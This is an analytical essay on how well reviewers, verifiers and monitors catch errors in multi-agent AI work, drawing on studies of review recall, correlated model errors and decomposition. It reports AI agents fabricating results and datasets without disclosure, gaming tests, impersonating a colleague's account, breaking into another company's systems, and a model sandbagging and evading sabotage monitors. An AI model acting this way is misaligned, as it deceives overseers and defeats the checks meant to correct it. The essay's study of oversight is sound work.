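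The full system improved accuracy by an average of 18.3% across three benchmarks compared with no verification. Its verification cost was 26.0% lower than that of a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error. Running ahead instead of waiting for each verifier reduced the average time to a fully verified answer by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark. Verified work may still take longer than unverified work.

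The main worker in these tests was an open model with 8 billion parameters. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which lowers p and reduces the benefit of a verifier. The benchmarks also count every wrong answer equally, but a company may care much more about some escapes than others.

### When human reviewers run out of time

Deming's k1, the cost of inspecting one part, stays the same however many parts the factory inspects. This is roughly true of an automatic check, but people have a limited number of hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company that reached this limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged.

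The company approached its target in the tenth month. By April 2026 it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers were reviewing them. The load on each reviewer had doubled, and the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
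| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Given the growth in volume, the percentages imply that people wrote comments in about two-thirds more reviews than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure how much attention each change received.

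The consequences for quality are unclear. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that these measures miss unnoticed defects, failures in service, and code that is hard to maintain. If the AI reviewers share the AI authors' mistakes, the defects they miss would be the kind that these measures detect late.

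The company also had unusually favourable conditions, with no spending limit on AI tools. Its spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Evidence from other organisations is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. The audit also found fewer human comments per thousand lines of code, which could mean that reviewers were paying less attention.

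A pull request is more like a fragment than an assembled product, so the burden at this company fell on process supervision. Final review would reduce that burden only if the reviewer could test the product without reading all of it, as with Bun's test suite, or if someone accepted that parts of it would go unread.

When time is short, a company can't follow the all-or-none rule, even if every check would be worthwhile. A reviewer with ten hours, at five minutes per fragment, can check only 120 of the compliance report's 200 fragments. One recommendation for code is to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. For the report, this would mean starting with the fragments that are likely to contain an error and where a missed error would do serious harm. An ambiguous clause about transferring data abroad would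 come well before a paragraph describing where the company keeps its paper files.

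## What a final reviewer can and cannot find

A recall of 0.9 would be very good for an AI reviewer of a long document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. Some of the errors were false statements. Others were gaps, such as a missing sentence on how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best reviewer found 71 of the 100:

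| Reviewer (selection) | Errors found | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 | subscription |

With a recall of 0.71, the invented compliance report would go out free of defects about 56% of the time, compared with 82% at 0.9. At the earlier price of $2,000 per escaped defect, escapes at 0.71 recall would cost an average of $1,160 per report.

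Recall also depends on how subtle the errors are. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything, and the figure of 71 comes from a harder set made afterwards. People wrote the ten papers, so the test doesn't measure how well a model finds a related model's mistakes. Song's reviewers, which averaged 20% to 40%, read AI-written text, but Song, like Litvak, had planted the errors. Stronger models have come out since both experiments.

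GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments per paper (see the comments column), of which about seven matched planted errors. Many of the rest may be sound, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Whoever acts on the review would have to check all 51 comments to find out which are sound.

Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Pooling the output of different models worked much better. The general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and adding the commercial tools brought Litvak's total to 93. All seven errors that no reviewer caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the reviews mentioned the possibility of unreported ones.

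When two workers write parts of a report and each assumes the other has covered a subject, only someone who reads the whole report, such as the final reviewer, can notice the gap. Gaps were the kind of problem these reviewers were worst at noticing. A list of what the report must contain would help, because the reviewer could look for each item instead of having to think of it.

Comparable figures for people reviewing long AI-made products are hard to find, and those for people reviewing human work are not encouraging. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. Conference reviewers do not set out to check everything, though. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS,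 another such conference, tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. NeurIPS has also twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

Better instructions may improve recall with little extra work. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that models missed flaws when asked for a general review of a paper and did better when told to look for errors. Those models are long out of date, but a company can easily test whether the same is true of its own reviewer.

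### Verifiers in runs that failed

Studies of failed runs show which naturally occurring errors reviewers miss. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into types. Incorrect verification, where a check approves bad work, made up 9.1% of the failures, and missing or incomplete verification another 8.2%. Some checks were superficial. For example, ChatDev, a team of agents organised like a software company, produced a chess program that compiled but did not work properly, because no check had compared it with the rules of chess.

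Cemri and colleagues then gave ChatDev an extra check against the overall goal of the task, which improved its success by 15.6%. This is good evidence for checking the product against the original request, though they warn that verifiers are "not a silver bullet". The models in their study date from 2024 and 2025.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same categories to compare failed and successful runs of agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. The paper treats these gaps as a sign that bad verification predicts failure. But the connection is partly automatic, because a verifier can wrongly approve work only if the work is flawed.

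The most detailed later study is by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs and trace each failure to its origin. In 44 runs a verifier had approved something wrong. The underlying faults were of different kinds:

| What the verifier let through | Runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information | 16 |
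| A made-up fact or result | 16 |
| A task garbled when one agent passed it to another | 6 |
| A misread observation | 4 |
| A faulty original brief | 2 |

Each kind of error would have needed a different check. A verifier can detect a made-up fact by looking for its source, but it can detect a garbled task only if it has the original request. In about a fifth of the runs from one system, a manager agent gave its team the wrong task, so the agents could do the work correctly and still fail. A final reviewer who has the user's original request is well placed to notice this, while checking each agent's work against its instructions would miss it.

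In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence in the record could have caught the error in 70 of the runs. Much of that evidence would not have reached the final answer, so the estimate supports giving the reviewer access to the process. They did not test the estimate by rerunning the agents with such a reviewer. No person checked Claude's annotations in full, although Claude placed the start of the trouble within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that had one. The study covers only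 failures, so it can't show how often verifiers succeed.

### Faults that leave no trace

The worker on the 140th fragment of the compliance report might write, without opening its contract, that the supplier deletes records after 30 days, because most suppliers do. The sentence looks like any other, but a reviewer who opens the contract can find out if it is wrong. If it happens to be right, the product has no defect, and the reader cannot tell that the worker guessed. In 25 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the trouble began when an agent asserted a fact, a search result or a check that it had never obtained or carried out.

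There are other faults that even a reviewer with all the sources cannot find. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The researchers deliberately mislabelled part of the data, so they knew roughly how high a valid test score could be. In one run the limit was 70%, and Agent Laboratory reported 71%. The code showed that it had used only part of the test data. In another run with the same limit it reported 66%, but it had made up its own dataset, according to its log, to make training faster. A reader who knew the limit might have questioned the 71%, but the 66% looked normal, and neither paper mentioned what had happened.

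Some of the faults showed up only across many runs. The researchers offered Agent Laboratory a list of 20 datasets and had it plan the same study 1,000 times. When it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever the list's order. Someone reading a single paper that uses four datasets can't tell that the system took them from the top of a list. The AI Scientist v2 chose the easiest datasets 18% of the time, but 47% of the time when its instructions included the best known score for each dataset.

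Discarded results are harder still to detect. If a system tries 20 useless methods, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, the chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A paper that describes only the method that looked successful can be accurate in every sentence. A reviewer could repeat the experiment on new data, which would probably expose the fluke, but that would take the work of a new study. The compliance report would have the same problem if one search found a breach in a system log, a second search with narrower terms didn't, and the report mentioned only the second.

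*The More You Automate, the Less You See* also found that a checker's detection was close to chance from the finished paper alone and clearly better with the logs and code. By contrast, in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a critic of coding agents often gained nothing from seeing the full record. But that critic could run the program, which exposes many faults. A reader can't run a paper, so they depend on what its writer chose to include. Logs also help only if they are informative, which is less certain if models stop reasoning in words that people can read.

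An agent's intermediate actions may also do damage outside the product. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. A final reviewer would have seen that the code was missing, but would have had no reason to check the list of user accounts, where the false name remained. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on a much more serious incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test.

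A reviewer who can see the process may still miss the relevant part, such as where the answer came from. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 runs by one team of agents and found that in 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers with access to the records attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the lead. Those agents may have made mistakes earlier, but nothing in the labels shows that the answer came from the software.

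Defenders of final review can reasonably argue that, for a single, easily checked fact, a correct guess serves users as well as a careful reading. The argument is weak when the product's value depends on how it was made, as with an experiment or a search for breaches. For example, a report that no breach was found means little if the agent searched only two of the 50 logs.

### Errors that models share

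A reviewer can also miss a fault in plain view if it tends to make the same errors as the model that produced the work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in three recent models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Each model picked the better answer in 400 pairs, and its choices matched the reference labels 91% to 93% of the time. But the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

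To express the loss, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information as the actual panel:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1) × c]

Here n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. The bracketed term has the same form as the one in Deming's formula for inspectors. With three judges and c = 0.56, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, so two of the three companies' models together add the equivalent of less than half a judge.

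The same figures show why overall accuracy is a poor guide to a reviewer's recall. Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors. When one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is

0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

If the first judge produced the work and the second reviewed it, the second would catch only about 40% of the first's errors, despite being right 92% of the time overall. The 40% figure is an illustration, not a measured recall rate, because choosing between two short answers is a different task from finding a defect in a long report.

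Unlike in the Hanabi games, difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the overlap. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each pair of answers was for a group of smaller open models, and the correlation between the leading models hardly changed. But some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. If a label is wrong and all three models choose correctly, the calculation counts this as a shared error. At 92% accuracy there are few errors, so a small number of bad labels could raise the correlation noticeably.

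Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and cheaper models built for making judgements had correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the cheaper models. According to the paper, its data can't separate several possible causes, including similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters.

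Shared mistakes also distort how a reviewer rates whoever did the work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right if it had given the same one. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A company that saves money by having a weak model review a stronger one's report should therefore expect false alarms as well as missed errors.

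Weak models can still be useful as additional reviewers. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of the small open ones. A panel of six leading and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. However, the 11-model panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the panel of three, because the weaker models sometimes outvoted the stronger ones.

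A final review can count an error as found if any reviewer reports it, rather than taking a vote. Litvak's pooled score of 93 was calculated this way. This suits a search for defects, because when one reviewer notices a wrong retention period, the fact that ten others missed it is no evidence that it's right. But somebody has to sort through every reviewer's false alarms.

### Products made to pass

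In 2008 suppliers in China sold watered-down milk that passed its protein test because it contained melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics. The usual test estimates protein by measuring nitrogen, which protein contains, and multiplying the result by 6.38 for milk. Melamine is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram of it registers as about 4.25 grams of protein. If a supplier waters milk down from 30 grams of protein per litre to 24, adding 1.4 grams of melamine per litre brings the reading back to 30.

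Melamine can cause kidney stones and kidney failure. According to China's health ministry, nearly 300,000 infants fell ill, and six deaths were possibly linked to the contaminated formula. The nitrogen test worked as designed, but it failed as a test of milk because the suppliers knew it measured nitrogen, which they could add more cheaply with melamine than with protein.

Unlike a discarded experiment, melamine stays in the product, and a laboratory that looks for it can find it. A chemist could also separate the protein from the milk before measuring nitrogen, which would expose the dilution whatever the supplier had added. So final inspection could have caught the dilution, but the case shows how a known, fixed test can lose its value once someone has a reason to beat it, even if the test was reliable when everyone was honest.

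AI systems create the same problem without necessarily intending to deceive. The empty functions in the Bun rewrite compiled, which was all Sumner had asked for.

METR met a related difficulty in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider its figures robust. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 honestly, passes 20 by exploiting a weakness in the test, and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if the cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. An evaluator who has only a list of passes and failures can't choose between these figures, because the list doesn't show which 20 passes were dishonest.

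### Tests that the producers have not seen

One way to protect a final test is to hide it, as Cursor did in its SQLite rebuild. A milk buyer could do something similar by choosing at random from several laboratory methods after the delivery arrives.

Hidden tests become less useful as information about them gets out, though. Litvak published the planted errors and acknowledges that this ends their use as a benchmark, since developers can now train or tune a reviewer on them. Litvak considers this acceptable because someone can repeat the exercise with ten new papers. A company would find it harder to replace a test suite of millions of queries. Even if the company keeps the test secret, reusing it reveals information. If the company tells the agents which parts failed, the next version is no longer independent of the test.

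Secrecy may also become difficult to maintain. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they would be evaluated, and by what standard, partly because they think hiding this from capable models is becoming infeasible. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently even if it doesn't know the questions.

A hidden test also covers only what its designer thought of. It can prevent an agent from memorising the answers, but it can't reveal an unauthorised action that doesn't affect them. In the compliance report, a hidden set of 20 facts from the contracts would be a good check on whether the fragments are accurate. But it wouldn't reveal that the planner had never assigned an important contract to anyone, unless one of the facts came from that contract.

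### Reviewers who see different things

Another approach is to use reviewers with different weaknesses. Lin describes several kinds that Cursor tried in its newer system. One received the worker's full transcript, another only the worker's output, and a third only the codebase. Others ran on different models, with different training and a different "personality". Lin concludes that "No single lens catches everything" but that reviewers with uncorrelated errors complement one another, much as a self-driving car can be safer than any one of its sensors alone.

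The three kinds of reviewer might differ because each sees different material. A reviewer with the transcript can notice that a worker never ran a test it claimed to have run. One that sees only the output can't be persuaded by the worker's explanation. One that sees the whole codebase can find two packages that do the same job. Only the last resembles a final reviewer as defined here, and even that one worked during the run, when agents could still respond to what it found.

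Lin gives no catch rate for any of the reviews, alone or combined, and only suspects that they did much to keep the quality up. He does say that review took far fewer resources than the work it examined. Litvak's experiment is better evidence that combining different reviewers helps, since the pooled models found 20 more errors than the best single model, though they still missed seven omissions. Adding another reviewer with the same paper and a similar request might not have helped, but anyone who carefully compared the edited papers with the originals would have found the gaps.

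### Experts who know the question

The best final reviewer may be a person who has worked on the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of review in July 2026. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions.

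The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers found the experiments badly motivated and the conclusions unsupported. One agent had tested a few signals inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

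The reviewers could infer some of the process from the finished papers. David Africa wrote of the other paper that the results seemed to come from choices made after the fact. The logs confirmed that something had gone wrong early on, when that agent settled on an approach after five hours despite having planned 42 hours of exploration. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. An expert can tell from a paper that the research is shallow, but needs the logs to learn that the agent stopped exploring with plenty of time and money left.

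AI reviewers did better here than one might expect. Each agent could send its finished draft to a separate agent that saw only the paper and a review form. Across fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found a lot of the same faults as the human experts. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as roughly equal. They responded to serious criticism by adding caveats instead of changing the research. When one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

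The AI reviews contained much of what the agents needed, but the agents used it poorly, so recall was probably not the main problem. A final review that lists 50 defects in no particular order can fail in the same way if the recipient has only an hour to act on it.

Two papers are not enough to show how good either kind of reviewer is. Both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them. The human experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and have published the reviews, along with the material they could release, so that others can judge.

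This kind of review is also expensive and hard to arrange. It took experts days, and they could do it well because they had already spent months on the question. For the compliance report, the equivalent reviewer would be a lawyer who had recently gone through the same contracts and logs, but a company that already has such a lawyer needs the report much less.

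## What checks on the fragments can and cannot find

Comparing a fragment with its source exposes an invented retention period that a final reviewer without the contract would miss. But the report can still be wrong even if every fragment passes this check. Suppose one worker on the hypothetical compliance report uses the customer-service log and writes that 400 customers asked the company to delete their data. Another uses the database log and writes that the company completed 380 deletions. Both statements match their sources, and the report concludes that the company has dealt with 95% of requests. But the 380 deletions are of accounts, not customers. If every customer has two accounts, the company has deleted all the data of at most 190 customers, or 47.5% of those who asked.

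The planner could have prevented this by telling both workers to count customers. A planner can also divide the task so that no worker gets the important question. Suppose one supplier holds purchase histories under code numbers, and another holds the list that links those numbers to names. Each contract may look acceptable alone, but together the suppliers can identify every customer. If each worker gets one contract, rewriting the two fragments won't fix the problem, because the fault is in the plan. VReAct's unbuilt decomposition verifier is meant for faults like this. A harmful purpose can also be visible only in the whole task, when each part looks innocent.

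How much this matters depends on how many defects come from the way the fragments fit together. Suppose a report has an average of two defects inside fragments, as before, and 0.5 in how they fit together. Perfect fragment checks with no final review would leave about 61% of reports free of defects. A final reviewer with a recall of 0.9 would leave 78% free of defects without the fragment checks, and 95% with them. If the average number of fit defects were only 0.1 per report, the fragment checks alone would leave 90% free of defects and the final reviewer alone 81%. These figures assume that the reviewer finds both kinds of defect equally well, which is doubtful given the omissions missed in Litvak's experiment.

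### The price of seeing more

The obvious remedy is to show each worker or checker more of the surrounding work, though models tend to become less accurate as their context fills up. Anchan and Sen modeled this trade-off mathematically. Their *attention tax* is the reliability an agent loses by carrying a long context, and their *handoff tax* is what a fresh agent loses by starting from a summary instead of the full record.

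They express both as log-loss, g = −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that a step fails. If steps fail independently, the losses add up, and the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−G), where G is the total loss.

In their running example, an agent reconciles a ledger at one transaction per step. Each transaction adds k = 400 tokens to the context, a summary takes s = 300 tokens, every token in context adds λ = 0.000005 to the log-loss, and each handoff costs h = 0.02. At step t, a single agent carries k × (t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent would. Adding up the extra loss over L steps and subtracting the cost of L − 1 handoffs gives the advantage of using a fresh agent for every transaction:

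D(L) = (L − 1) × (λ × k × L / 2 − λ × s − h)

This is positive when

L > 2 × (h + λ × s) / (λ × k) = 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5

One agent should therefore handle a ledger of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of agents does better on longer ones. The chain improves further if each agent takes several transactions, because it needs fewer handoffs. On a long ledger, the best number of transactions per agent is √(2h / λk), or about 4.5.

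If accuracy didn't fall as context grew, a single agent would never do worse than the chain, however long the task. Anchan and Sen think this effect of context explains why some researchers have proved that single agents are better and others have found the opposite.

These results are proved only within the model, which assumes that steps fail independently, that extra context never helps, and that a summary is never better than the full record after adjusting for length. The numbers in the example are invented but plausible.

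### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then measured the two taxes on computer-generated ledgers, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000. Some entries referred to an earlier transaction only by its number, so the agent had to find an amount from up to twelve steps back. Agents in the chain left each other notes with the balance, any money on hold and the latest transactions. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it held more than 36,000.

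From the single-agent runs and a separate set of trial handoffs, they calculated that the chain should start to win at 10 transactions. They also predicted how often each system would get every step right apart from percentage fees, with each note carrying the balance forward unchanged. The table compares those predictions with the results on 100 ledgers of each length, and adds how often the final balance was exactly right:

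| Transactions | Single agent, predicted / observed | Chain, predicted / observed | Correct final balance, single agent / chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 50% | 61% / 69% | 49% / 64% |
| 50 | 1% / 6% | 27% / 24% | 4% / 18% |
| 100 | 0% / 0% | 7% / 11% | 0% / 10% |

The predictions are good, but they don't test the crossover, because the shortest ledger had 20 transactions. The uncertainty range for the crossover runs from 6 to 27, so it could lie above 20. The results count as predictions because the calculation used no results from the chain, but Anchan and Sen didn't commit to them in advance. They settled their method of analysis after all the runs had finished.

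The loss from each handoff is even less certain. The estimate is 0.036 per handoff, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the notes may have done no harm or even helped. The test also covered only one small model on one kind of task, and even the best system got only a tenth of the longest ledgers right.

The results for fees, which Anchan and Sen left out of their predictions, are the most useful for designing fragment checks. A 2% fee on a balance of 50,000 is 1,000, but if an earlier mistake has reduced the balance to 40,000, an agent that does its arithmetic perfectly will charge 800. In the chain, the error rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth. Yet among the fees after the fiftieth transaction, only 3 of 55 were wrong when the incoming balance was correct, compared with 283 of 340 when it was incorrect.

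A checker that saw only the balance an agent received and the fee it charged would probably have passed most of those 283. Checking the handoff note against the previous agent's work wouldn't have helped much either, since 99 of 100 notes in the trial handoffs carried the balance forward unchanged and would have done the same with a wrong balance. The checker has to catch the original mistake when it happens or recalculate from the opening balance. Simple code can do that recalculation for a ledger but has no equivalent for a legal argument.

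Some defects in a fragment are much easier to catch than others. In an earlier pilot, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, but at the longest setting 51 of 200 replies left out the required answer line, though 47 of those still gave the right number. A few lines of code would have caught all 51 omissions, but only four of the 12 wrong answers.

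### Do verifiers help most at the handoff?

The ledger experiment had no verifier, so it could not test one of the model's more practical claims, that verification helps most at the boundary between agents. That claim depends on the untested hypothesis that a fresh verifier shares fewer failures with the producer than a self-check does.

Let e be the chance that a step fails, and e_r the chance that a retry fails too. In the model, a verifier with effective recall q_eff lowers the failure rate by

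q_eff × e × (1 − e_r)

Suppose both chances are 5% and the verifier's nominal recall is 0.9. The failure rate falls to 2.9% if half of the failures are shared, as they might be in a self-check, and to 1.6% if a fresh verifier shares only a fifth of them. Both shares are invented, and the case for putting verifiers at handoffs depends on the difference between them.

Anchan and Sen cite research in which models asked to reconsider an answer in the same context tended to repeat the error. Zhang and colleagues' separate critic also did better than agents checking themselves, though it worked at the end of the task and not at a handoff. But a fresh verifier has no new information unless somebody gives it some, and it uses tokens that the worker could have used to get the step right. Anchan and Sen propose a direct test that runs the same verifier prompt on the same work, once inside the original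 context and once at the boundary.

### Judging one step without the rest

Checking a fragment assumes that someone can judge it without seeing everything else. In a talk about delegating open-ended work, Stuhlmüller explained why Ought hoped this was possible. Someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery can't tell which expert's advice is better or follow all the reasoning behind it, but they can tell which of two summaries of a clinical trial is more accurate. Ought wanted to break questions that people can't judge for themselves into many that they can.

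In one demonstration, a judge had to decide whether a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp could have worked, without having read the article about it. One expert answered the judge's questions honestly and another tried to mislead. A television programme had built a boat from the material, which seemed to support the plan. A further question led to a quotation in which the programme's makers doubted that the method would work for a carrier. The judge could weigh that quotation without knowing anything else about the subject.

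Ought (2020) then tried the method on claims about 49 film reviews. Of these claims, 24 were true and 25 were false. An expert who had read the review supported each claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges evaluated each step without seeing the others. For example, a judge might see a subclaim and its quotations and estimate how likely the subclaim was to be true. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

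Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the evidence split into steps, the strictest settings let through one of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. More moderate settings let through nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

In eight of the nine, the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that he was excited about the politics. In fact, he admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could only quote from the review, and had no sentence to quote that would show the gap.

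Other fragments were misleading out of context. Quotations calling the activists in a film "rich kids" and "slumming brats" supported a claim that the film was about high-school activists, but the rest of the review made clear that they were older and that one was a college graduate. A judge who sees only a few short quotations can also reject a fair summary, because a review can praise a film over two paragraphs without any single sentence that proves it.

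The experiment doesn't show that dividing the work further helps. Arguments with one layer of evidence did about as well as those with two, and the judges disagreed widely with each other. Ought suggested simpler steps, larger trees of claims, and rebuttals that could describe a gap instead of quoting the text around it, but had not tried them. The judges were also people who saw only a few lines of text, whereas a model checking the compliance report could be given the whole contract. Still, the AI reviewers in Litvak's experiment had whole papers and missed omissions too, so checking earlier may not help much with omissions.

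### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, attacked the broader idea in his 2022 post *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*. He thinks people are bad at dividing hard problems, and that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows it. He accepts that assembly lines work and that a hundred people can get more done than one, but he doubts they can when each of them does only something small and simple. Ought wanted to use decomposition to make advanced AI safe. Wentworth argues that such a plan could fail because of a single subproblem that can't be split without losing a crucial consideration.

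He also worries about which messages get passed up a chain of summaries. A worker far down may return an alarming argument instead of the answer it was asked for. If the argument is persuasive, each agent above passes it on. Across thousands of workers, the messages that reach the top may be the most persuasive ones, even if every worker is honest.

One commenter on the post objected that successful start-ups tend to employ more people, which would be odd if dividing work didn't help. Wentworth answered that success often leads to hiring, rather than the reverse. Another argued that companies are inefficient mainly because their employees want different things, a problem that copies of one AI needn't have. Wentworth said he had seen the same coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. Nobody in the exchange had measurements that could settle the disagreement.

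Ought had at least started collecting evidence about people. Ought (2018) describes a relay in which each participant worked on a problem for a strictly limited time, such as ten minutes, before leaving it to the next person. A participant later compared it to coming back to one's own work after a break. Without good notes on what to try next, participants spent part of their time working out what had already happened, so handoffs use up people's time too. A defender of Ought replied that it had always planned on much larger systems with automated help, so a failure by a few people in ten-minute turns wouldn't show that the idea was hopeless.

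A company needs much less than Ought did, because it has to divide only the problem it has, rather than every problem. An audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen discuss, tested systems on working through investors' transactions buried in long price tables. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered several times and took the most common answer. When an expert designed the division of work, with separate agents to extract and calculate for each investor, the score rose to 96.5 for about 16% more money. Systems that organised the agents automatically gained at most 6.6 points, at roughly two to five times the cost.

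That supports Wentworth's view that good divisions are hard to find, but not the stronger conclusion that they aren't worth looking for. It also suggests having an expert work on the plan before running 200 checks on the pieces. But a good plan can't make up for a worker that is unreliable even on small pieces. With the same expert design, GPT-4o went from 22.1 to 22.6.

### Can the record of the work be trusted?

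A supervisor who can't judge a fragment from its text may look at how the worker produced it. For a language model, the fullest account is often its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. That reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the model does.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The news site Forkast reports scores for control over reasoning of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

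Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is reassuring, but a drop in flags is harder to interpret when the model has also become better at avoiding them.

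These are OpenAI's findings about its own product, but it has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its safety system. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that this kind of monitoring has "no good substitute now".

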